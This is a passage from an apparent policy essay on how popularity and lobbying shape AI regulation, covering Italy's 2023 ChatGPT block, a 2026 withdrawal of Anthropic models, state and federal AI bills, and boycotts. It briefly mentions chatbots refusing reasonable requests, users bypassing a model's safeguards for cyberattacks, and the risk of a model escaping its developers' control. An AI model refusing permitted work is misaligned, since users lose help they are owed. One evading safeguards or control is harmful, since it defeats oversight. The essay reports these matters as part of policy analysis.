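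The results vary widely. The 2023 study found that Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two working days, then recovered quickly. *Beyond Code* (2025) estimates an immediate fall of 8.7%. But *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) found that less experienced programmers produced slightly more without ChatGPT, while experienced ones got less done on routine tasks. One explanation it considers is that ChatGPT had been distracting people.

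All these estimates include programmers who got round the block, so they may understate its effect on those who lost access to ChatGPT. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* points out that many employers prohibit VPNs on work computers, which would have kept some people from evading the block during office hours. The studies cover only public projects. Hardly anyone had built ChatGPT into their work by the spring of 2023, so a similar block in 2026 would probably disrupt far more people.

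Service resumed on 28 April, after OpenAI made changes that the authority had demanded. It published more about how it used personal data, gave people a way to object to the use of their data in training, and started asking Italians to confirm their age. Matteo Salvini, a deputy prime minister, had called the block disproportionate, but there is no sign that protests by users decided the outcome. Parliament elects the authority's members for seven years, so users could not vote them out.

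The order made a popular product unavailable for four weeks. Most of the changes the authority wanted stayed in place afterward, but they were hardly noticeable to users and took almost nothing away from them.

### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models

The US government has also taken AI models away from the public. On 12 June 2026 it applied export controls to Anthropic's two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The models had the same underlying capabilities, but Fable, which was for the general public, had more safeguards than Mythos, which was for selected organisations.

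The order covered only foreign nationals, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. But Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company could not check users' nationality in real time. Anthropic therefore suspended both models for everyone, including Americans.

Officials feared that someone could bypass the safeguards on Fable and use it for cyberattacks. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites a newspaper report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised the problem with the White House. Amazon invests in Anthropic and also competes with it. According to CEPA, a policy research group, the White House called the order a last resort, while Anthropic said it had received a 90-minute ultimatum and no technical details.

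#### Who brought the models back

Anthropic objected that the government was recalling a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people. The product, Fable 5, had come out only three days earlier, according to Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), and few users can have become very attached to it in that time. Anthropic's older models and its rivals' models were still available.

The same source, a guide for business customers, mentions open letters from researchers and an 18 June letter in which House members of both parties demanded the legal justification for the order. But nothing suggests a mass campaign by ordinary users like the one to save GPT-4o.

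Ordinary users were also the last to regain access. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to a group of American organisations, which included more than 100 companies and federal agencies according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. If public anger had been the main pressure, officials would have had more reason to restore Fable first.

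Negotiations between the company and the government are a better explanation. Anthropic (2026) says it worked closely with officials to train an improved classifier, a program that detects and blocks the reported technique. The company also promised to let federal authorities test new models before release. Anthropic maintained that several weaker models could do what the technique had made Fable do, so the new classifier may have mattered partly because it helped both sides reach a settlement.

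The company and the government both had good reasons to do so. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove notes that investors would worry about the government's power to switch off the company's models. The government had to consider the wider industry. Lawfare, a site on law and national security, observed at the time that a long ban could shake confidence in American AI. In Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026), an industry source said that foreign customers would hesitate to buy AI that Washington could disable.

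Business customers therefore probably influenced the outcome, though more because officials worried about future sales than because the customers protested. This influence is closer to structural power than to platform power, since officials feared losing business rather than votes. The available accounts do not show how much weight officials gave this concern.

*Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users complained of worse performance and tighter restrictions after the product returned. The promise of government testing also remained after the ban ended, and Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) regards it as part of what amounts to a licensing system.

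### Votes, substitutes and ways round

| Restriction | Who bore the loss | Could they vote? | Alternatives | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seat-belt interlock | Buyers of new cars | Yes | Very few new cars without it | Congress abolished it in 1974 |
| TikTok law | Users of all ages, for less than a day | Mostly | Instagram, YouTube | New owners after a year of non-enforcement |
| Australia's age limit | Children under 16 | No | Games, messaging apps, evasion | Still in force |
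| Italy's ChatGPT block | Everyone in Italy who used it | Mostly, but not for the regulator | VPNs, other chatbots | Ended after four weeks, when OpenAI made changes |
| Controls on Anthropic | All users of two models | Many | Older models, rival companies | Ended after 18 days, when Anthropic added safeguards |

The interlock is the only one of these restrictions that users' complaints clearly ended. It irritated voters every time they got into the car, they had no comparable product to switch to, and Congress was about to face an election. None of the other restrictions met all three conditions.

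Whether users can vote seems to matter a great deal to whether a restriction lasts. Australian children lost more than American TikTok users did, at least as the law is written, and more than half of those affected opposed it. Their opposition has hardly threatened the law, because most of their parents support it. TikTok's adult users lost the app for a few hours, and a president then refused to enforce a law that both parties had passed.

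Easy evasion makes a rule less effective, but it can also reduce opposition to it. Italians with a VPN had less reason to write to a politician, and Australian 14-year-olds who still have Instagram have little reason to protest. Evasion doesn't always prevent opposition, though. Many drivers disconnected their interlocks, and Congress still received letters of complaint.

The Italian and Anthropic cases are weak evidence of how people would react to permanently losing a chatbot they had relied on for years. Both restrictions ended within weeks, and each company could get its restriction lifted by changing its product. A three-day-old model also has few devoted users.

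Governments also choose which restrictions to attempt. Officials who expect an uproar may never propose a rule, so the known cases probably overrepresent restrictions that met weak resistance. These cases show that some restrictions on popular products survive, but not how many others politicians dropped before proposing them.

The AI rule most like the interlock would interrupt adults every time they used a chatbot, for example with a compulsory identity check before each conversation. It would irritate people who had done nothing wrong, and they would know whom to blame. A requirement to test a model before release would be more like the airbag, which most drivers never notice unless they need it.

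## How the politics of AI rules compares with the social media record

In May 2023, less than six months after ChatGPT came out, Senator Richard Blumenthal opened a hearing on AI by saying that "Congress failed to meet the moment on social media" and now had to act on AI before the threats became real. The following week, *To Move Forward with AI* (Carlton and Neikrie, 2023) warned that legislators had only a short time before AI products became as entangled with society and as hard to hold to account as social media.

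Warnings like these rely on AI being similar enough to social media that the history of social media can predict what happens with AI. But people may not depend on chatbots the way they depend on Instagram, and even if they do, politicians may treat the two differently.

### What a chatbot shares with a social network

*Generative AI Regulation Can Learn From Social Media Regulation* (Appel, 2024) compares 21 features of generative AI and social media and finds that they share 12. Both record what people do, learn their preferences, moderate content and hide how they work. Appel concludes that, for regulators, most of the remaining differences are of degree, not kind. A version published in 2025 as *Position* at ICML, a machine learning conference, recommends borrowing from the social media debate and investing in transparency, oversight boards and access for researchers, and in protecting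 young people and elections.

Appel was mainly interested in how companies moderate content. The nine differences matter more for predicting whether users will resist rules. A chatbot does not connect its users with each other, so it lacks the network effect of social media. It also usually stops after one answer, while a social media feed continues as long as the user keeps scrolling.

Appel also noted that social media companies make most of their money from advertising, while the main AI companies had tended to sell subscriptions. A company that sells advertising earns more when people stay longer. This difference is shrinking, because OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026.

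| | Social media | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Network effects | Strong, because friends are on the platform | Weak |
| What a user loses by switching | Contacts and followers | Saved history, and a familiar manner |
| Using several at once | Very common | Very common among keen users |
| Business dependence | Advertising and sales | Software and daily work built around a model |
| Liability for content | Mostly falls on whoever posted it | Less settled, but the company's own system wrote it |
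| Visibility of harm | Gradual and disputed | Sometimes recorded word for word; catastrophic risks hard to see in advance |

### How easily users could leave

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) reports a late-2025 survey of people who used AI chatbots. Of the 170 who gave complete answers about which chatbots they used, 17.6% had used only one platform in the past six months, and more than half had used three or more. The researchers conclude that chatbots are interchangeable tools and that users can switch between them with almost no difficulty.

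The sample was small and unusual. Awan and colleagues recruited mainly through technology forums on Reddit and professional networks. About 80% of participants used AI daily, and more than a quarter were software developers. A survey of the general public would probably find many more people who had used only ChatGPT.

Using several products is also weak evidence that people can easily leave any one of them. People on social media typically use several platforms too, yet many feel stuck on each because it connects them to different people. Chatbots are easier to swap because most of them can do the same job. The rapid fall in ChatGPT's share of American prompts in 2026 is better evidence of this than the number of AI apps a developer uses.

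Awan and colleagues also asked 69 people who paid for ChatGPT what they would do if the price rose by 25%. About 44% said they would keep their plan, 22% would move to a cheaper one, 20% would switch to a competitor, and 14% would stop using AI tools. The group was very small and the question was hypothetical, but fewer than half said they would pay the higher price, even though all of them were keen enough to pay already.

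AI assistants may become harder to leave as they accumulate personal information about their users. Sanders and Schneier compare this information to the following that people build up on a social network, which is also painful to abandon. They suggest that regulators require companies to let people take the information to a rival. Memory of this kind was the second most common request when Awan and colleagues asked people which features they wanted. A portability rule would give users something they lack, so any resistance to it would probably come from companies.

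### Businesses that build on a model

A person can open another chatbot in seconds, but a company that has adapted a model to its own data and tested its software with it would have to repeat much of that work to change models.

On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees warned about this kind of dependence in American companies' use of Chinese *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers (The Record, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*). Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor were among the companies that had adopted such models, which are cheap and easy to customise. The chairs called this a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years.

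Business customers could resist a rule more effectively than ordinary users because there are fewer of them, each has more at stake, and many already employ lobbyists. This was true to a lesser degree of social media, since many small businesses advertise on Facebook. Yet the chairs treated growing dependence as a reason to act soon. They proposed to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, which would not affect most of the companies that use them.

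### Who answers for what a chatbot writes

A chatbot's maker has a weaker claim to Section 230 protection than a social network does, because the chatbot itself composes the answers. Chris Cox and Ron Wyden, who wrote the law, have both said that it doesn't cover what AI systems generate.

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Google and Character Technologies, which runs the companion app Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. He had grown attached to one of the app's chatbots. Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway declined to accept that argument at such an early stage and let most of the case proceed, including the claim that the app was a defective product. Both companies agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in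 April 2025, sued OpenAI that August, and seven similar cases followed in November.

A court refused to dismiss Garcia's case less than three years after Character.AI opened to the public. Facebook had been open for almost 15 years before the Snapchat speed filter case gave lawyers a reliable way around Section 230.

Harm from a chatbot can also be easier to show a jury. In the Los Angeles trial over Instagram and YouTube, jurors had to ignore the posts the plaintiff had seen. In a chatbot case, the conversation is usually the main evidence. Companies can still dispute the cause, because a transcript can't show whether the person would have been safe without the chatbot. But parents and journalists can be angry about a specific conversation in a way they never could about averages in adolescent mental health.

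These lawsuits have already limited what some users can do. In November 2025 Character Technologies stopped people under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots, although no jury had reached a verdict and no federal law required it. Adults may notice subtler changes, such as more refusals, if fear of lawsuits leads companies to make chatbots more cautious. In the survey by Awan and colleagues, "censorship", which included refusals of reasonable requests, was the second most common frustration after false information. Someone who is tired of refusals can now try a more permissive chatbot such as Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI. A liability rule for the whole industry would leave users with fewer such alternatives.

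### How soon the first rules came

If popularity delays regulation, rules on chatbots should have taken at least as long as rules on social media. Facebook reached 100 million users in August 2008, and ChatGPT an estimated 100 million in January 2023. The table shows the time from those dates to an early binding rule aimed at the product or its content. It leaves out older privacy and fraud laws, which applied to both from the start.

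| | Social media | AI |
|---|---|---|
| US states | 6½ years: California lets minors delete their own posts (January 2015) | 1¼ years: Utah makes businesses tell customers who ask that they are using generative AI (May 2024) |
| Congress | 9½ years: websites lose some protection if they help sex traffickers (April 2018) | 2¼ years: publishing sexual images of people without consent, including AI fakes, becomes a crime (May 2025) |
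| European Union | 15 years: the largest platforms must assess and reduce risks (August 2023) | 2½ years: makers of general-purpose models must document them and respect copyright (August 2025) |

Choosing different laws would change these numbers, but probably not the order. AI got its first rules much sooner in all three places, although chatbots spread faster than social networks did.

Some of these rules require very little, such as Utah's, which requires only an honest answer to one question. The federal law on sexual images covers real photographs as well as fakes, and it applies to the people who publish them and the platforms that host them. Congress has passed no general law on how AI companies design or test their models, so in that respect its record on AI looks much like its record on social media. The EU also had a head start, because the European Commission had proposed the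 AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Legislators added duties for general-purpose models while they were negotiating it. Europe was similarly able to respond quickly to the Snowden affair because it already had a bill.

Regret about social media probably helped too. Blumenthal and many state legislators wanted to regulate AI early because they thought they had acted late on social media. If lawmakers expect that history to repeat itself, they may act early enough to prevent it.

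But the technology also moves faster. In the essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei, who runs Anthropic, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. According to the essay, AI models could hardly program four years earlier and now write most of the software at the leading AI companies. A law that takes two and a half years may be quick by the standards of social media and still arrive after the systems it was written for are no longer in use.

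### Rules on chatbots and children

In October 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a law requiring operators of companion chatbots to have a plan for responding to users who mention suicide. Every three hours, operators must also remind users they know to be minors that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue. By August 2026 there were nearly 100 state chatbot bills, according to *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026).

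Newsom vetoed a stricter bill on the same day. It would have kept children from using any companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. Newsom wrote that its restrictions were so broad that they might amount to a total ban for minors, who needed to learn how to use AI safely. This is one of the clearest cases of a politician rejecting an AI rule because of what users would lose. The industry had lobbied against the bill, so Newsom may have had other reasons. Still, his choice fits the popularity claim, because he signed the bill that left the product in place.

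In Congress, rules on children's use of chatbots are now tied to rules on their use of social media. Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) explains that the House's KIDS Act would require parental controls for AI chatbots as well as for games and private messages. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that the Senate Commerce Committee's rival proposals also cover addictive design and chatbots. The CHATBOT Act, a separate bill from Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Brian Schatz, would let parents set time limits and turn off rewards and notifications.

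These provisions have therefore run into the same dispute between the chambers that held up the social media bills. That dispute can stall them even if no senator fears ChatGPT's users. Congress also has plenty of proposals. Constantin (2026), in *Congress's AI bill pile-up*, reports that in about ten days around 4 July, members introduced bills to protect minors from chatbots, label AI-generated content, and use AI against childhood cancer and tax fraud. Constantin expected almost none of them to pass.

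### Rules on catastrophic risk

Legislators have also tried to prevent much larger disasters, such as someone using AI to make a biological weapon or a model escaping its developers' control. Such rules apply to *frontier models*, the most capable systems, and mostly require their makers to test them, write safety plans and report accidents. Users would notice almost no difference, except that a new model might come out later.

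Users' attachment is probably not the main obstacle, because these rules have not passed far more easily than limits on teenagers' chatbots. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to guard against catastrophic harm and be able to shut a model down, or face legal action. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. Newsom vetoed it that September over objections that had little to do with anything ChatGPT users would have lost. He argued that it regulated models by size and cost rather than by how people used them, and that it might slow innovation.

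A year later Newsom signed a weaker law, SB 53. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and protect employees who raise concerns, but it leaves out most of SB 1047's liability. New York followed in December 2025 with the RAISE Act, after its governor, Kathy Hochul, insisted on bringing the bill closer to California's law. In both states, the bargaining was over how much to require of companies.

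In September 2026 senators were drafting a stronger bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that the bill would give developers a duty of care to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators were John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. They disagreed about who should run the safety tests and how much power the government should have. Nobody had published a text.

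A duty of care is also the part of the Kids Online Safety Act that House members found hardest to accept. A duty covering catastrophic risks may be easier to defend in court, because preventing a biological attack has less to do with free speech than preventing teenagers' depression. But the AI bill's supporters have no equivalent of the bereaved parents who campaigned for children's safety, because nobody has yet lost a child to the kind of disaster they want to prevent.

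### The attempts to override state laws

As states passed AI laws, companies and their allies asked Congress for *pre-emption*, a federal law that would override the state laws. In May 2025 the House approved a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the moratorium. Seventeen Republican governors had objected to it, and Marsha Blackburn, the co-sponsor of the Kids Online Safety Act, said it could leave children unprotected.

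Supporters of pre-emption failed again when they tried to attach it to a defence bill late that year. In December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. He also called for a federal law to replace them, except those on child safety.

Later proposals were more modest. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June 2026 draft by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, which a safety group criticised for doing too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) reports that the draft would override state laws for three years and write some existing federal AI programmes into law. The Senate's draft on catastrophic risk would also override state laws.

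The social media debate had no close parallel to the moratorium proposed in 2025, which would have suspended state AI laws without offering federal rules in exchange. Disputes over state privacy laws helped kill a federal privacy bill in 2022, but that bill would have given Americans new protection.

Supporters of pre-emption argue that small companies cannot follow 50 sets of rules. The argument has some merit for a start-up with ten employees, though California's SB 53 places its heaviest duties only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. But the argument is about companies' costs, and users of a chatbot have little reason to care which government regulates its maker. The 99–1 vote suggests that senators thought it riskier to appear to shield AI companies than to leave state rules alone.

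### Europe's postponement and its new ban

The EU began to weaken its AI Act before much of it had taken effect. The Act places its heaviest duties on *high-risk* systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a university place. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, which came into force on 27 July 2026, delayed many of these duties days before they were due to begin. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, in The National Law Review (2026), gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

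Businesses pushed for delay. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The European Commission said that the technical standards companies needed were late and that it wanted to make Europe more competitive. If the duties had begun on time, ordinary users would have lost nothing and job applicants would have gained some protection. Colorado, the first American state with a broad law of this kind, also postponed its law before it took effect.

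The same amendment banned AI tools that people were using. From 2 December 2026, the AI Act prohibits "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes, and AI systems that generate sexual images of children. Early in 2026, Grok users had caused an international outcry by making sexualised pictures of real women and children and posting them on X.

European legislators thus delayed duties that few users would have noticed, but banned a product that people were using. If users' attachment were the main obstacle to regulation, we would expect the opposite. Nudification apps are an easy target because hardly anyone will defend them in public and their victims can be identified. But the ban does suggest that visible harm matters more than the number of people who would miss a product.

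### Who pays to resist, and with what arguments

In the United States, the most visible resistance has come from *super PACs*, groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats in the 2026 elections. The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single national rulebook. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was also among its biggest donors. Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

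Their largest contest was a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million to help him. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. The result may make other legislators hesitate to write AI laws, but it is weak evidence that voters disliked those laws.

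The networks were more cautious in the autumn. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) analysed election records up to late October and found that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Rick Claypool of the campaign group Public Citizen thought the companies had underestimated how much people hated data centres and feared for their jobs. The most Leading the Future spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

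Facebook and Google relied mainly on lobbyists, while Uber relied on lobbyists and its riders. In addition to lobbying, AI companies and their investors have spent tens of millions of dollars on elections within four years of ChatGPT's release. They do not seem to have asked large numbers of users to contact Congress, as TikTok did in 2024. Either they doubt that users would respond, or they have not yet faced a bill that would take away a popular chatbot.

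Opponents of AI rules mostly appeal to economic growth and competition with China. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that receives some of its money from technology companies, makes both arguments in *Will AI Regulation “Avoid Past Mistakes” or Just Make Different Ones?* It warns that early regulation could be enormously expensive, without estimating the cost, and that the United States is losing ground to Chinese industry. The argument about China is strongest against rules that would delay American models for a long time, and weak against a duty to publish a safety plan. China has had binding rules on public chatbots since August 2023.

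Politicians now find the argument about growth harder to ignore. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026) reports that technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in the days after Democrats won control of Congress, apparently because investors expected the new majority to be harder on the industry. Many Americans' pensions depend on those shares, so a legislator might hesitate over an AI bill because of voters who have never used a chatbot. In that case the industry's influence would come from structural power rather than platform power.

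Users' convenience comes up much less often, and mainly in debates about children. Ambrose, who also writes for ITIF, argues that applying social media rules such as age checks to chatbots would at minimum inconvenience adults. The seat-belt interlock is a reason to take this concern seriously. However, it applies to age checks, and users would not have to show identification for a laboratory to test its next model.

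### Companies that ask for rules

In the autumn of 2026, several heads of AI companies asked the government to restrain them. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reports that their increasingly urgent warnings in September met political intransigence in Washington. VandeHei and Allen's *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for strict limits on the same day at the start of December.

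Amodei's proposals were the most detailed. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) lists mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, outside evaluators inside the companies, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps build the next one. Amodei also suggested that the government be able to block training or releases. OpenAI's leaders said companies should have to prove their safety measures before building more capable systems.

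David Sacks, a White House adviser, called Amodei's plan *regulatory capture*, meaning that an industry gets rules that serve its own interests. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) also raises the possibility that the companies simply wanted to keep out competitors. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thinks Trump is wrong to say that no regulation is needed but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the rules.

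The suspicion is reasonable, because audits take up a smaller share of revenue at a company that earns billions, and a federal law could free the largest developers from stricter state laws. But some of the proposals would work against the companies that made them. A compulsory wait before using a new model to build the next one would slow the leading company and give rivals time to catch up. The Senate draft would cover only the most advanced models, so a small company would be exempt until it became a serious competitor.

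Social media companies asked for rules too. In March 2019 Mark Zuckerberg called for new internet regulation on harmful content, elections, privacy and moving data between services. Congress did not pass such a law, and Meta continued to lobby against bills it disliked. A company can sincerely want regulation and still oppose every bill proposed. OpenAI's position is already unclear, since its leaders asked for limits while its president helped pay for the main campaign for light regulation.

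The companies' appeals complicate the idea that lobbying explains why Congress is slow. Some of the firms that would have to obey the rules want them, but large investors do not, and the White House has mostly sided with the investors. The executives may also be poor advocates. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reports that legislators and the White House had come to see them as a serious political liability. By late 2026, AI companies seemed to have many users but few supporters, which gives them little political protection according to Culpepper and Thelen's theory.

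### The case against learning from social media

Some critics object to the comparison with social media itself. ITIF points out that people don't agree on what earlier regulation should have done. Some wanted platforms to remove more posts and others wanted them to remove fewer, and both groups now say that Congress acted too late. Laws can also do unexpected harm. For example, ITIF says that regulation meant to reduce online sex trafficking can put sex workers in danger. The most prominent American law of that kind is the 2018 law described above as Congress's early rule on social media, so passing a law sooner would not necessarily have been better.

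This is a good argument against copying particular laws but a less convincing one for waiting, because ITIF also says Congress should have passed a national privacy law years ago. The delay did not resolve the disagreements over that law.

Ambrose accepts that suicides and other tragedies have made it clear that children's use of chatbots needs rules, but objects to age checks for everyone, bans for minors and legal time limits. Ambrose would prefer a setting that lets parents mark a device as a child's, and would require apps with age-restricted content to check it. Adults would hardly notice the setting. But it would do nothing for children whose parents never turned it on, and there could be many of them, since evidence from Australia suggests that parents know less than they used to about their children's social media use.

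In *AI Is Not A Product*, Leicht worries that the usual product rules would remove some of AI's benefits and still miss some of its harms. The knowledge that makes a model a good tutor can also help a criminal, so a regulator who looks only at the harm may also remove the benefit. Inspecting products one by one would also miss harm that builds up across many of them. Leicht argues that if smartphones and social media did damage teenagers' mental health, no single phone or app caused it, and stricter checks on each release would not have prevented it.

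Product rules can also miss catastrophic risk, because a company might lose control of a model that it uses internally but hasn't released. Leicht would rather regulate the companies that build AI and the resources they use, starting with transparency about how they operate. California's SB 53 does some of this. Amodei's proposed wait would apply before a model helped to build its successor, even if the model had not been released.

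Leicht accepts that this approach would let some preventable harm happen, including scams and lost jobs. Parents suing over a child's death are unlikely to find that acceptable, and few legislators would make that argument to them. But Leicht also warns that supporters of AI regulation have limited political influence and can waste it on the wrong rules. Rules for children's chatbots and rules for frontier models already compete for time in the same Senate committee. Cruz cancelled a session on AI legislation before the August recess, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety.

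## Whether people who stop using a product change what its maker does

The fifth premise of the popularity claim is that subscription cancellations don't make AI companies behave better, or at least not enough to replace rules. If cancellations did, delays in regulation would do less damage, because a user who dislikes a company's behavior can cancel the same day, while legislators can take years to pass a safety rule.

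### How leaving could influence a company

Customers who leave could influence a company most directly through the revenue it loses. They can also influence it through other people. Journalists may report the departures, which hurts the company's reputation among people who had never thought about its conduct. Engineers may become embarrassed to work there, and investors may start to doubt its forecasts. A customer who moves to a rival strengthens that rival and shows it that different conduct can attract business. Politicians may take a wave of departures as a sign that voters care about an issue.

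The number of people it takes to change what a company does varies widely. A company with 50 million subscribers would barely notice losing 50,000 of them, but if those 50,000 posted screenshots of their cancelled accounts, they could make the evening news. A few dozen senior researchers threatening to resign might worry the company's leaders even more.

Managers also learn from exit only that something is wrong, not what it is, as Hirschman pointed out. A customer may cancel a subscription because they object to a military contract, or only because they have found a cheaper chatbot. The subscribers who got GPT-4o back in August 2025 did so by complaining, and they told OpenAI exactly what they wanted. A boycott combines exit and voice, because the people who leave also say what would bring them back.

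### What one departure does to profit

When a customer leaves, the company's profit changes by a simple sum:

lost profit = subscription fee + advertising revenue − cost of serving the customer

For most software, the cost of serving one more person is close to zero. But a chatbot uses computing power for every answer, so a customer who uses it heavily is expensive to serve. The monthly figures below are invented.

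| Customer | Brings in | Costs | If the customer leaves, profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light subscriber | $20 | $4 | falls by $16 |
| Heavy subscriber | $20 | $50 | rises by $30 |
| Free user who sees advertisements | $0.50 | $1 | rises by $0.50 |

A boycott by a chatbot's free users, or by its heaviest subscribers, could save the company money for a while. *赛博义父终于扛不住了* (梁, 2026) reports that light subscribers may leave OpenAI with a surplus, while people who constantly use its most complex models consume computing worth far more than their fee. OpenAI still wanted to keep them. In October 2026 it reset the usage limits on Codex, its coding product, on 14 of 28 days, giving customers more usage for the same price.

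Companies have good reasons to keep users who lose them money. Some free users later subscribe, and investors look at how fast a product grows. How much a user is worth also varies between companies. Charles River Associates' *Three Bets on AI's Future* (2026) compared AI assistants' shares of daily users with their revenue per user in December 2025 and found the three leaders in entirely different positions.

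Facebook's users do not pay either, but Meta earns far more from them. Its revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was about $17 per daily user. People who scroll more see more advertisements, so the most attached users are usually the most valuable. Losing many free users would therefore hurt Meta's revenue more directly than OpenAI's, although network effects make a mass departure harder to organize.

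Even for a subscription product, a large boycott can have little effect on revenue. Alberto, in *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?*, imagines 10 million people leaving ChatGPT. If 5% of them had been paying $20 a month, OpenAI would lose $10 million a month, or $120 million a year. That is 0.4% of the roughly $30 billion in revenue the company was aiming for in 2026.

### What research on boycotts has found

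Most boycotts seem to fail. The psychologist Monroe Friedman examined 90 boycotts called or threatened in the United States between 1970 and 1980, and found that about a quarter achieved at least part of their aim. The sociologist Brayden King's *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (2008) covers well over 100 boycotts reported in major American newspapers between 1990 and 2005. Roughly a third of the targeted companies made some concession.

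King's rate is probably too high for boycotts in general, because the sample includes only boycotts that newspapers covered. The boycotts people remember are even less typical. Alberto reports that the Dutch historian Rutger Bregman, an early promoter of the campaign against ChatGPT, pointed to the boycotts of Nestlé in 1977 and Bud Light in 2023. Bud Light was an extreme case. Its American sales fell by more than a quarter and stayed low for months after conservatives objected to its promotion with a transgender influencer.

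A 2020 boycott of the food company Goya was just as prominent online but had the opposite effect. Opponents of President Trump called for the boycott after Goya's chief executive praised him. In *Spilling the Beans on Political Consumerism* (2023), Jūra Liaukonytė, Anna Tuchman and Xinrong Zhu found that Goya's sales rose by 22% because Trump's supporters bought more. Sales returned to normal within about three weeks.

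Lost sales do not seem to be the main reason that companies give in to boycotts. King found that companies conceded more often when a boycott got more newspaper coverage, and when their sales or reputation were already declining. King has since said that media attention predicts success better than the number of people who sign a petition or stop buying. Publicity can also worry investors. In an earlier study of protests against American companies, King and Sarah Soule found that the companies' share prices tended to fall, but by no more than 1%.

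A company that fears for its reputation can try to repair it without changing what campaigners objected to. In *Keeping Up Appearances* (2013), McDonnell and King looked at 221 boycotts and found that the targets responded by publicising more of their good works, especially when the boycott had attracted a lot of press coverage.

These studies mainly concern companies with paying customers. They suggest that a small campaign can succeed if it is newsworthy, particularly against a company already in trouble. They also suggest that companies tend to make concessions the public can see.

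### Campaigns against Uber, Facebook and WhatsApp

On 28 January 2017, New York taxi drivers stopped collecting passengers at Kennedy airport for an hour to protest against Trump's ban on travellers from seven mostly Muslim countries. Uber then announced that it had switched off surge pricing there. Many people thought the company was trying to break the strike, and #DeleteUber spread across social media. Uber later told investors that hundreds of thousands of customers had stopped using it within days.

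Uber's chief executive, Travis Kalanick, left Trump's business advisory council on 2 February. This was a quick and clear success, but a small one, and Trump dissolved the council that August anyway. The loss of customers lasted longer. Estimates from card payments put Uber's share of American ride-hailing at 84% at the start of the year and 77% by the end of May. Lyft offered nearly the same service in the same cities, so riders gave up little by switching. However, Uber faced several other scandals during those months, including a former engineer's account of sexual harassment at the company, so #DeleteUber cannot explain the whole decline.

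#DeleteFacebook followed the Cambridge Analytica revelations in March 2018. In a Pew survey that summer, 26% of American adults who used Facebook said they had deleted the app from their phone in the past year, and 42% had taken a break of several weeks or more. Yet Facebook's daily users in the United States and Canada stayed at about 185 million throughout 2018, and its revenue rose by 37%. People who had deleted the app could still use the website or come back later. Some probably spent the time on Instagram, which Facebook also owned. Facebook did restrict the data that outside apps could collect, but regulators and journalists were demanding that as well.

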